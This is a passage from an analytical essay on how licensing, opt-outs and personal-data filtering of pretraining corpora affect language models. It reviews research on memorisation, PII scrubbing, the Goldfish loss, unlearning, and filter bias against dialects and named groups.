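At every size, models trained on the Common Pile and Common Corpus scored below those trained on any of the curated datasets with mixed licences. The MixtureVitae model nearly matched the FineWeb-Edu model on the overall average, but almost entirely because of MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where the FineWeb-Edu model scored about as well as blind guessing. Nezhurina and colleagues observe that at this size, training on instructions and worked answers strongly affects MMLU scores, and MixtureVitae contains plenty of both. Its advantage on these tests may therefore come mostly from practice at answering questions rather than from greater knowledge.

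How well openly licensed text compares with scraped text also depends on which scraped dataset is used. In the test by Kandpal and colleagues, the Common Pile beat plain FineWeb on school science. In this comparison, it scored 0.36 on the harder ARC questions, against 0.48 for FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier had picked for its educational value. The academic character of openly licensed text is an advantage only over scraped text that has not been selected for the same quality.

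Nezhurina and colleagues conclude, with good reason, that licence status alone does not predict performance. MixtureVitae and Common Corpus are both permissive, yet their scores differ by 0.09 on the full average, while FineWeb-Edu is only 0.01 above MixtureVitae. The mix of subjects, the filtering, the model's size and the choice of tests all affect the result. Without the two unusual tests, though, all three permissive datasets score 0.05 to 0.11 below FineWeb-Edu. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but using only permissively licensed data seems to lower performance, and good design can reduce that loss but has not yet eliminated it.

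The ranking also changed with model size. MixtureVitae was eighth of nine among the smallest models and fourth among the largest, so a developer who tested permitted datasets only on a tiny model would have rejected the best of them. Nguyen and colleagues report in the dataset's own paper that it surpasses FineWeb-Edu at the largest size. In the later comparison, which shares several researchers with that paper, it ranks just behind. The difference is small, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters is still small.

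The nine datasets provide no direct evidence about the balancing test, because licences don't cover personal data. They do show more generally that when a rule removes whole kinds of text, the damage depends heavily on what the developer replaces them with.

### What can replace the missing text

The easiest substitute for more permitted text is to train on the same text repeatedly. Kandpal and colleagues trained the first Comma model on its best sources six times and on patents and some old books at most once. By their figures, the 1 trillion training tokens include only about 315 billion tokens of unique text. They trained the second model on the same mixture about twice, so some sources were used as many as 16 times. They expect diminishing returns from this repetition and think a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would have done better.

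Repeating training text also creates a problem under data protection law, because it increases memorisation. Repeating StackExchange six times repeats whatever its users wrote about themselves and their colleagues. A developer who replaces excluded websites with repeated text uses personal data from fewer sources, but the resulting model may reproduce more of it.

Developers can also have a language model write new text, but that model may itself have learned from scraped pages. Nguyen and colleagues accept synthetic exercises only if the starting text is permissively licensed or in the public domain and the model that wrote them also has a permissive licence. That licence covers the use of the model's parameters, however, and doesn't show that its training text was licensed. Kandpal and colleagues left out synthetic text because no one has settled whether a developer can put an open licence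 on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

Whether data protection law constrains the use of synthetic text depends on what the text contains. A made-up word problem about trains contains no personal data, even if the model that wrote it was trained on some, so a student model can learn arithmetic from it free of that constraint.

By contrast, if a model rephrased the planning report's web page, the new version would probably still mention the councillor's vote and the resident's asthma. Both would remain personal data, because the legal definition does not depend on who or what wrote the sentence. They would also be harder to remove, because a search for the original wording would miss them. Retroactive filtering would fail too if the dataset no longer recorded the page's address.

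MixtureVitae contains rephrased web text of this kind, some of it from Nemotron-CC, a large web collection. A later version of Nemotron-CC supplied 7% of the text in the last main stage of Apertus 1.5. Xu and colleagues prefer sources that keep the original web addresses, so that they can apply opt-outs later. Some image collections no longer had the addresses, so they could not filter these by website and could only record that fact.

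Text that a model writes from memory may contain facts about real people that the model learned from websites that have since opted out, and the text has no web address linking it to those sites. The rules in MixtureVitae check the licences of the model and the starting text, so they would not detect such facts. A developer could lower the risk by asking the model for exercises and avoiding open-ended requests for facts.

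Judging by the scores, synthetic exercises also seem to be a poor substitute for the text lost to opt-outs and privacy filters. Those restrictions remove local facts and ordinary people's language, which algebra exercises don't contain. MixtureVitae caught up on exam-style questions but stayed well behind FineWeb-Edu on HellaSwag (0.55 against 0.67), where everyday writing helps most. The experiment did not separate the effect of MixtureVitae's synthetic part from the rest, so this is only a plausible reading.

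Developers could regain the excluded text by paying for it. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Licences therefore make more sense for a few valuable archives than for the whole web.

In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to judge from clinical trial reports whether a treatment had raised or lowered an outcome. All 2,657 training articles were free to read, but only 1,431 had a licence that met his conditions. A model trained on all of them scored 0.940 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, and a model trained on only the permitted ones scored 0.925. The second model was also given longer excerpts, which had helped in earlier tests, so the loss from the licence rule may be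 somewhat larger than this difference. The loss is modest given that the rule excluded nearly half the articles, but fine-tuning on one narrow task needs far less text than pretraining does.

With a paid licence, the developer would know which publisher the text came from, which makes later deletion requests easier to handle. But the licence would not provide a legal basis for processing the information about the resident's asthma.

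A model can search the web when someone asks a question. This helps with rare facts, such as how a councillor voted, which a model may fail to learn even when the page stating them is in its training data. The developer can also stop showing a page as soon as its publisher or a person mentioned on it objects, which is impossible with a fact stored in the model's parameters. Search is less help with dialect, humour or the way people write to each other, because a model must train on a lot of such language before it can use it.

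Search also moves the legal dispute from training to the point when the model answers a question. OpenAI no longer promises that its page fetcher will follow robots.txt, and the Court of Justice's adviser thought Google may be infringing copyright by using articles to answer queries. Fetching a page about an identifiable person also counts as processing personal data under the GDPR. A developer who kept the planning report out of the training data would still need a legal basis to fetch it when a user asks the chatbot who complained about the traffic.

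## What removing personal data does to a model

A developer can also keep a web page and remove only the personal details on it. This filter comes closest to the purpose of data protection law, and it keeps far more text than skipping whole websites does. In the experiments published so far, models trained on such text still handle language well, but they can miss most of the facts about named people that they would otherwise have learned, and they may write a placeholder where a name belongs. Removing some people's details also changes how likely a model is to output other people's, sometimes making it more likely.

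### Finding the details and replacing them

Some personal details have a fixed format, so a developer can find them by matching a pattern, such as an @ sign between two strings of permitted characters for email addresses. Pattern matching is fast enough to run on a whole web corpus, and the Apertus developers relied on it. Names have no fixed format, so finding them requires a trained recogniser, a smaller model that labels words as part of a person's name, a place or an organisation. After finding a detail by either method, the developer can delete it or replace it with a placeholder or an invented substitute.

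Suppose the planning report contains this sentence: "Jane Holt of 12 Mill Lane (phone 555 0142) told Councillor Peter Ward that traffic fumes make her asthma worse."

| Method | Text that remains | What a model can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | Jane Holt of 12 Mill Lane (phone PHONE1) told Councillor Peter Ward that traffic fumes make her asthma worse. | Everything except the phone number |
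| Patterns and recogniser, with deletion | of (phone) told Councillor that traffic fumes make her asthma worse. | That fumes can worsen asthma, and some broken grammar |
| The same, with placeholders | PERSON1 of ADDRESS1 (phone PHONE1) told Councillor PERSON2 that traffic fumes make her asthma worse. | How residents complain to councillors, and a habit of writing placeholders |
| The same, with invented substitutes | Ruth Bell of 40 Station Road (phone 555 0187) told Councillor Mark Dean that traffic fumes make her asthma worse. | Natural English, and the false claim that Mark Dean is a councillor |

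Pattern matching alone keeps Holt's phone number out of the model but leaves her health data in it. The other methods work only if the text names her. If the newspaper had written that "the baker opposite the primary school" has asthma, no pattern would match and a recogniser would probably find nothing to mask. The sentence would still be personal data, because many people in town would know who she is. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a sentence about the 44th president of the world's most powerful country, which identifies him without using his name.

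Recognisers also make plain mistakes. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft, on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details. They had inserted the details themselves, so they could count how many the tool missed.

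| Detail | Share of real cases that Presidio masked | Share of masked passages that were real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 100% |
| Phone numbers | 99% | 99% |
| Names | 100% | 69% |
| Locations | 62% | 56% |
| Dates | 100% | 13% |

The filter left more than a third of the locations in the text. It also masked quantities of medication because they looked like dates, and mistook clinics and law firms for people. A model trained on the result would learn less about doses, though no data protection rule requires this. Such false positives may cause much of the damage from this kind of filter, and a better recogniser would reduce it without any loss of privacy.

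### When one person's data affect another's

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that removing one person's details from a corpus also affects other people in the data. They inserted email addresses from the archive of the collapsed energy company Enron into Wikipedia passages and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the result. Each address occurred exactly once, and the team had checked that the model had not already memorized any of them.

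To test which addresses the model had memorised, researchers gave it 25,000 prompts, each a run of ten tokens picked at random from Common Crawl. The model wrote 256 tokens for each one, and the researchers searched this output for addresses from the training text. The prompts had no connection to the people whose addresses these were, so the test measured what a model produces without being asked for addresses. More targeted prompts could have drawn out more.

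Borkar and colleagues saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training run. Some addresses were missing from the output of the copy saved just after the model had trained on them but appeared in the output of a later copy, although the model had not seen them again in between. The researchers call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses.

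The addresses surfaced mostly because the model later trained on text with similar names. One John's address may surface after the model trains on the addresses of several other Johns. The researchers checked this in 177 such cases by deleting the later passages that shared a name with the address and repeating that stage of training. The model then revealed only 10 of the addresses. A developer who finds no leaks in a model and later fine-tunes it on new data can therefore expose people from the old data.

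Another experiment added people's addresses in steps, fine-tuning a fresh model on each of ten datasets that ranged from a tenth of the addresses to all of them. The model trained on half the addresses leaked 57, while the model trained on all of them leaked 283, about five times as many. Up to about 7.5 times as many addresses from the smallest dataset leaked once the other nine tenths were added, even though the data of the people in it had not changed. These figures apply when the model picks each token at random from the most likely candidates, as chatbots commonly do. When it always picked the single most likely token, the total rose less steeply.

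Conversely, this result supports using broad filters, even imperfect ones. If a filter removes nine in ten addresses, the rest should also become harder to extract, because the model has trained on fewer similar addresses.

The third experiment simulated opt-outs by individuals. The researchers collected every address that the model output, deleted these from the training text and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model no longer output the deleted addresses, but the same 25,000 prompts now extracted addresses that had not appeared before. The researchers needed four rounds of deletion and retraining before these prompts extracted no more addresses, and different prompts might still have extracted some. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect.

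Two training runs never give identical models, so some new leaks could be accidents. To rule this out, the team retrained five models on unchanged data. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than the models retrained on unchanged data. The original model was already close to leaking the newly exposed addresses, since it predicted them better than the addresses that never leaked.

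Deleting a person's data and retraining the model works for the person who objects, at least against the prompts in this test. But it may harm the privacy of someone else, who has perhaps never heard of the objection form. A developer that grants requests in batches would therefore have to test each new model for everyone's data, not just the objectors'. Because the balancing test weighs the interests of everyone in the corpus, a right to object is a weaker safeguard than it looks if the developer relies on it alone. Filtering out a whole type of detail before training treats people more equally and doesn't depend on their finding a form.

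These experiments used fine-tuning on a small dataset, not pretraining on trillions of tokens. Assisted memorisation also appeared in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and in Google's Gemma with 2 billion. But Borkar and colleagues tested only email addresses, which often consist of a first name and a surname in a predictable order, so one person's address helps a model produce another's. A remark about a neighbour's asthma has no such pattern, and it is unknown whether training on other people's remarks would help a model produce it.

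### Placeholders where a name belongs

Furukawa and Oprea also measured what a model loses when its training data is scrubbed. They used a language model to extend medical and legal questions from Reddit into longer conversations. In the added part, the user asks for something that requires personal details, such as an email to a doctor or a list of nearby hospitals, and supplies those details. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, once on the original conversations and once on copies in which Presidio had replaced the personal details with placeholders.

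The two models were close on general measures. Perplexity worsened only slightly, from 2.37 to 2.47 for the medical conversations and from 2.25 to 2.37 for the legal ones. The difference was much larger for requests that required personal details. The first model left no placeholders in its replies, while the scrubbed model left them in 35.7% of its medical replies and 15.2% of its legal ones. A patient might give her name and date of birth, ask for a letter to her doctor, and get one signed "PERSON", because the scrubbed model had trained on letters that ended that way.

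The measure counts placeholders and doesn't check whether replies are correct, so a score of 100% doesn't mean the replies were right. Furukawa and Oprea don't dwell on the fact that the names and phone numbers in the unscrubbed conversations were invented, and assigned to made-up people whose age, sex and medical history fitted the original question. In effect, the study compares placeholders with carefully invented substitutes, and the substitutes avoided the problem. This supports the EDPB's suggestion of replacing real names with fake ones, at least for private individuals such as Jane Holt, but it doesn't solve the problem of the invented councillor.

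The loss may also be smaller if the placeholders occur only in the pretraining corpus, because fine-tuning on conversations with ordinary names could then teach the model to use the details a user provides. In this study, the placeholders were in the replies the model was trained to imitate.

### Pretraining without names

Cohen and colleagues went further and removed names before pretraining. In each document, a recogniser replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other things with numbered placeholders, using the same placeholder each time a name recurred. It left numbers and dates in place. The team checked 50 documents and estimates that the recogniser missed 10–13% of the mentions, mostly rare names. This weakens privacy, because an unusual surname is more likely to identify someone than a common one. The method also gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different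 placeholders, so a model can't link them to the same man.

The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the ordinary text and the other on the masked text. The table gives results, in per cent, for the pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Task | Ordinary text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts without help (LAMA) | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| Recalling facts without help (SQuAD) | 27.5 | 1.9 |
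| Answering from a supplied passage (SQuAD) | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Checking claims against evidence (FEVER) | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| Spotting answers that the evidence does not support (HaluBench) | 70.4 | 80.3 |
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 75.0 | 80.7 |

Recall nearly vanished, but everything else improved, probably because a model that cannot answer from memory learns to use the text it is given. Randomly masking words or damaging the text in other ways brought only marginal gains, so the names themselves seem to matter.

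Part of the drop in recall from 33.8% to 3.7% probably comes from the masked questions rather than the masked corpus. Cohen and colleagues also masked the names in the questions they put to the model, and a program restored them in the answers. A model asked where PERSON1 was born could hardly have known, whatever it had learned. The evidence for the improvements is also limited, because the team fine-tuned both models on each benchmark before testing them, and 20 billion tokens is only 1/750 of Apertus's 15 trillion.

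The masking was also far broader than data protection law requires, since the GDPR does not protect the names of rivers or companies. A developer would presumably want to mask private individuals and keep heads of government, but would then have to decide about everyone in between, including Councillor Ward. No published experiment seems to have masked private individuals in a pretraining corpus, kept public figures, and then tested what the model knows about those figures. The MixtureVitae dataset excludes English Wikipedia's biographies of living people, but it differs from other datasets in so many other ways that its scores can't isolate the effect of excluding them.

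A filter that removes sensitive details about a politician but leaves neutral mentions could weaken a model's recall of what it learned about them from other text. Something similar happened in one variant of the Persian experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, where the training text repeatedly mentioned the subjects of the test questions in neutral sentences and the model's recall got worse. The researchers suspect that the model learned a shallow representation of each subject, which weakened what it had already learned from English text. They also mention the repetition itself as a possible cause.

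False statements about people are a separate concern, because the EDPB applies the GDPR's accuracy principle to a model's outputs as well as its training data. The closest evidence again comes from Cohen and colleagues, though it concerns facts in general. They gave both models a tool for searching Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, 13.2% of the masked model's answers were unsupported by its search results, compared with 21.5% for the ordinary model. In a related test that always supplied search results, the masked model declined to answer 19% of the questions and the ordinary model 11%.

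A chatbot of this kind, asked about Councillor Ward, would look him up or decline to answer. But these benefits depend on masking the user's question too, and few developers would build a product that way. If an ordinary chatbot's training data contained nothing about the councillor, it might invent an answer when a question named him. Filtering could then reduce the personal data in a model while increasing the false claims it makes about people, and the same law covers both. A team that already had two such models could measure this fairly easily.

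### Making models memorise less

Developers can also leave personal data in the corpus and try to stop the model from reproducing it. Under the EDPB's draft, measures against memorisation and regurgitation can help a developer pass the balancing test.

Deduplication is the easiest of these measures, and developers do it anyway. But in the Enron experiments, every extracted address had occurred only once in the training text. Deduplication gives much less protection to personal data on a page that appears on a single site than to data on a page that a hundred aggregators have copied.

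Another approach changes the training itself. Normally a model adjusts its parameters to predict every token of a text. The Goldfish loss, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues used for Apertus, skips some of them:

L(*θ*) = −(1/|*G*|) × Σᵢ *G*ᵢ log P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, and P is the probability the model gives that token based on the ones before it. *G*ᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it is skipped, and |*G*| is the number of tokens that count. If every *G*ᵢ is 1, this is the ordinary loss. The model still uses a skipped token as context for later ones, but is not trained to predict it. When the model later has to reproduce the passage, it must guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess tends to lead it away from the original.

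The training of Apertus skipped 2% of the tokens, chosen by a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before each one. Exact copies of a passage therefore had the same tokens skipped. If the choice had been random, the model could have learned the tokens skipped in one copy from another.

To test the method, the Apertus team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the corpus between one and 128 times. They then gave the finished models the beginning of a passage and compared the models' next 500 tokens with the original using Rouge-L, the share of the original that reappears in the right order, with or without interruptions. Unrelated text scores about 0.18. The larger Apertus model scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on passages it had seen 128 times, so it had memorised almost nothing word for word. A calibration study had found that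 skipping 2% of the tokens did not harm performance on other tasks.

Leaving aside tables and other repetitive text, 22 of 10,672 test passages failed, with scores of 0.7 or more. All came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many versions of these works with different line breaks. A single shifted token changes the calculation and moves the gaps, so the versions supply each other's missing tokens. The same could happen to a news report that many websites reprint in their own layouts, and exact deduplication would miss those copies too.

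The Goldfish loss has a more basic weakness for personal data, because personal details are often too short to include a skipped token. In a passage of 500 tokens, training skips about ten, enough to interrupt a recitation. But if each token has a 2% chance of being skipped, a ten-token phone number has no gap in 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of cases. The link between Jane Holt and asthma may depend on only one or two tokens, in which case a gap is even less likely. The Goldfish loss also isn't meant to stop a model from learning facts, which is why it reduces performance so little. Apertus's results are good evidence that it won't recite a novel, but much weaker evidence that nobody can get personal details out of it by asking. A developer who wants to show that a model is anonymous has to rule out both recitation and the extraction of personal details.

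Differential privacy offers a firmer guarantee by adding random noise during training so that no single record can influence the model much. However, according to Furukawa and Oprea, earlier work found that making it strong enough to protect personal details makes models substantially worse.

### Why unlearning is not yet a remedy

Removing specific data from a trained model would solve many of these problems and let people object at any time. But the EDPB concedes that developers can't yet do this easily.

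The most thorough method is to delete the data and train the model again without it. Doing this for every request is too expensive for a large model. It also exposed new people in the Enron experiments. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model's parameters so that it stops producing certain information. Borkar and colleagues did not test whether these methods also expose other people.

It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. In the Enron experiments, models often lost addresses during ordinary training, and some came back when later text contained similar names. A model could pass a test on the day of the deletion and fail it after the next update. It may also pass only because the testers used the wrong prompts.

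Researchers are still developing ways to check such claims. *LACUNA* (2026) is a testbed for measuring how precisely unlearning methods locate the information they are supposed to remove. It inserts information about invented people into a model, covering 27 kinds of personal attribute, and focuses on removing four of them. Using invented people makes the measurement cleaner because the testers know everything the model was taught about them. A real request is harder because Holt's asthma might have reached the model through the newspaper, a reprint and a neighbour's blog, and the developer would have to remove what the model learned from all three without damaging its information about asthma or other people called Holt.

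## How missing sources change a model's behaviour and language

Most of the benchmarks discussed so far test knowledge and common sense. A model trained without some sources can keep its scores on these benchmarks but still interpret some people's language less accurately than others', or give different answers to questions that have no factual answer. Filters contribute to this by removing text they were not meant to remove.

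### How an accurate filter makes millions of mistakes

In a hypothetical corpus of one billion web pages, 2% contain sensitive personal data, such as a resident's asthma mentioned in a planning report. The developer's filter catches 95% of these pages and wrongly flags 2% of the pages without such data.

| Pages | Total | Filter removes | Filter leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 20 million | 19 million | 1 million |
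| Harmless | 980 million | 19.6 million | 960.4 million |

The filter removes more harmless pages than sensitive ones, although both of its error rates look low, because harmless pages outnumber sensitive ones by 49 to one. If *s* is the share of sensitive pages, *c* the share of them that the filter catches and *e* the share of harmless pages that it wrongly flags, then the harmless share of everything removed is

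*e*(1 − *s*) / (*e*(1 − *s*) + *cs*)

In this example, 51% of the removed text is not sensitive. That share rises as sensitive data becomes rarer, and would be 91% if only 0.2% of pages were sensitive.

A filter's mistakes fall mostly on text that resembles its target. Losing 2% of the harmless pages would hardly matter if the mistakes were random, since removing almost 8% of the tokens at random in the Persian experiment described earlier left a model's recall of facts nearly unchanged. But suppose that 20 million of the harmless pages are about health, and that the filter wrongly flags 40% of those and about 1.2% of the other harmless pages. It still removes about 19.6 million harmless pages, or 2% of them, but that includes two fifths of the harmless pages about health.

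A second check can keep many pages that a first filter would remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step filter for text that might help someone build a biological weapon. The first step flagged any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 9.36% of the documents for the final phase of training. A small language model trained on examples labelled by experts then read only the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them. This second step took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

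Developers could build a similar filter for health data, but it would probably make more mistakes. A filter can recognise virology by its vocabulary, whereas a sentence about a woman with asthma reads the same whether she is real or fictional.

### Whose text disappears

The word list that Google's researchers used to remove obscene pages from C4 is an early example of a filter that also removed other material. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

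The researchers also estimated which variety of English each document was in, using a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The word list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Among identity words, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to get a document removed. In a sample of removed documents that the researchers read, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

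Ethnic origin and sexual orientation are also special categories. C4's list removed text about them by accident, whereas a keyword filter for special categories would target it. It is reasonable to infer that a crude legal filter would remove even more text by and about minorities, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Quality filters remove some kinds of websites more often than others. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with a page on which the owners describe themselves. They then applied ten common filters to another page from each site. One was a copy of GPT-3's quality filter, which scores pages by their similarity to Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of pages removed a third of those by home inspectors. Pages by correspondents and game developers scored highly.

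Language filters removed pages from some regions more often than from others, even though all the pages in the study had already passed a first check for English. One language detector removed pages from East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages contained a translation next to the English text, and on others the detector misread names of people, places or products as a foreign language. Differences in how many pages each country hosts add to the regional imbalance. Dodge and colleagues estimated that the United States hosts 51% of C4's pages and that India hosts only 3.4% as many, although many Indian websites may use servers abroad.

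Lucy and colleagues found that one widely used set of filtering rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages, partly because company pages are shorter and more repetitive. They had expected filters to favour organisations' polished prose. A privacy filter would probably remove more of individuals' pages instead, because personal websites contain many names and details about families and illnesses, while a product catalogue contains almost no personal data.

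In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) updated the work on dialect by searching 12 English corpora for African American Language, their term for the variety that many African Americans speak. The table shows the share of documents that a classifier labelled as African American Language.

| Corpus | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
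| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The team also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

Even these small shares are probably too high. Three native speakers read a sample of the C4 documents and found features of the variety in fewer than half of them. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Of the texts that did have such features, the readers thought that 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect. A model trained on C4 therefore sees little of this variety, and much of what it sees is imitation. (The readers also rated texts as stereotypical or inappropriate, but agreed so little that those figures mean less.)

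Fan and colleagues used the FineWeb-Edu corpus, which has only about 16,000 such documents among 1.8 billion. The small data compliance gap they found is therefore not evidence of how opt-outs affect a model's grasp of the dialect.

Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. Most of the filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. If they are right, skipping forums and social networks could remove more everyday dialect than any classifier does. The EDPB's draft recommends skipping some of these sites, and many of them block crawlers anyway.

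None of these studies trained a model on the different corpora, so they measure what a model could learn, not how it treats people. More text in a dialect does not always benefit its speakers. Deas and colleagues cite a finding that African American users prefer chatbots that answer in mainstream English, and warn that collecting more of a community's writing without its consent may increase privacy risks. Lucy and colleagues also note that some authors would rather have their writing left out.

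### People who are named

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested how seven filters affect mentions of people in samples from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They found mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and looked up each person's gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" to mean, roughly, people from formerly colonised countries and minorities of such descent in the West. The table shows the percentage of mentions that four of the filters removed.

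| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Filters against harmful text removed women more often than men, and quality filters did the reverse. Pornographic actors partly explain why the harm filters removed women more often, since they were the Western women those filters removed most. Other removals were errors. For example, one list of hateful terms often matched the words "married to".

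The filters have a modest effect on the corpus as a whole. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering. Based on the published figures, they would account for 21.2% after C4's word list is applied and 24.7% after the filter that favours pages linked from Reddit. Women are underrepresented in these samples mostly because of the web itself and Wikidata, which lists more men.

This is the closest available evidence on how a filter for identifiable people might affect different groups, but it covers only people notable enough for a database entry. Jane Holt, the resident in the planning report, would not qualify. A legal filter would probably remove mostly people like her and keep the famous, so a model trained on the result would probably learn about private life mainly from celebrities and fiction. No published experiment has tested this prediction.

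### Politics and national varieties

Opt-outs may also change the political mix of news in training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58% of politically neutral news outlets blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. A crawler that obeys these blocks would collect a more partisan selection of news. A model trained on that selection would not necessarily give more partisan answers, because news is a small part of most corpora and fine-tuning can change a model's tone.

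The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that common filtering pipelines still remove minority dialects and languages with little text online, partly because language detectors are unreliable for them. Filters that use Wikipedia as the standard of quality keep mostly Standard American English in the third person. The review also cites earlier work in which such filters favoured text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's wealth and its filter scores, so this bias may operate within countries more than between them. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) looks for a bias toward American English in six pretraining corpora, including C4 and Wikipedia.

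### Do European languages lose most?

Meta argued that models trained without Europeans' public posts would serve Europeans poorly. Evidence on opt-outs only partly supports the stronger claim that European languages lose the most when developers restrict their data. According to *Apertus*, opt-outs removed a larger share of English tokens than of tokens in the other languages combined, and among those languages, the losses fell mainly on the larger European ones.

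A model could lose less text in a small language than in English and still end up worse at the small language, because fewer other websites repeat what a blocked one reports.

Data protection law could affect languages differently from robots.txt. A company outside the EU might filter personal data only where it thinks the GDPR applies, and use language as a simple way to decide. It would then filter Danish and Slovak heavily and Hindi hardly at all. English would lose text about people in Ireland but keep text about Americans, from which a model can learn much of the same language. Danish has no comparable body of text from outside Europe. Languages spoken almost entirely in the EU could therefore lose the most text under a legal filter, even though they do not under opt-outs, but this is an inference and not a measured result.

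Filters may also be less accurate in small languages, for which developers have fewer labelled examples. Suppose the filter in the first calculation wrongly flagged 6% of harmless Maltese pages instead of 2%. In a million Maltese pages, it would remove 19,000 sensitive pages and 58,800 harmless ones, or about three harmless pages for every sensitive one. A developer might prefer not to filter Maltese. The Apertus team, for example, ran its toxicity classifier in only nine languages. Leaving a language unfiltered keeps more of its text but gives less protection to the people mentioned in it.

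### Removing a whole subject

A few teams have deliberately changed pretraining data and then tested what the model knew or how it acted. Their results apply only partly here, because they removed or added chosen subjects, while applying the legal test removes some websites, data about identifiable people and sensitive details.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with the text that their biology filters flagged and some without it. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from the final phase. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

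To test for dangerous knowledge, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. Many of the questions were easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In a second, harder version, the model had to judge how likely each answer was without seeing the other options.

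The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They showed no clear loss on common sense, reading, or the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore through further training. The team fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models regained less of the knowledge than models whose developers had tried to suppress it after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid that suppression but did not bring back the knowledge the filter had kept out. However, the filtered models could answer questions using a relevant scientific abstract when the team put one in the prompt.

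This result supports removing personal data before training. In the Enron experiments, models recovered email addresses after being fine-tuned on something else, which can't happen with a fact the model never saw. But the comparison is limited because text on dangerous biology is concentrated in documents with recognisable terms, while Holt's illness might appear in any local news report or neighbour's post. A chatbot that can search the web may also find the report even if it was removed from the training data.

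The same result suggests that crude health filters could leave a model with just as little medical knowledge without lowering its average on general benchmarks much. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may change a model's behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks do not cover.

### When bad examples help

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data is better at keeping a model from learning specific knowledge than at preventing tendencies such as rudeness. A recipe for a toxin comes from a small number of documents, but rudeness needs no precise knowledge, so a model may pick it up even from a filtered corpus.

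Filtering toxic text out of training data can make a model produce less of it, but also make the model worse at recognising it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), one filter removed the most toxic 9% of The Pile, a large English corpus. On a test that gives the model harmless openings to continue, the score for toxic continuations fell from 44.4 to 39.9. The model also became slightly worse at recognising toxic language on three of four tests, by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

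Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the mixture, in steps of five percentage points, and the team trained each model twice.

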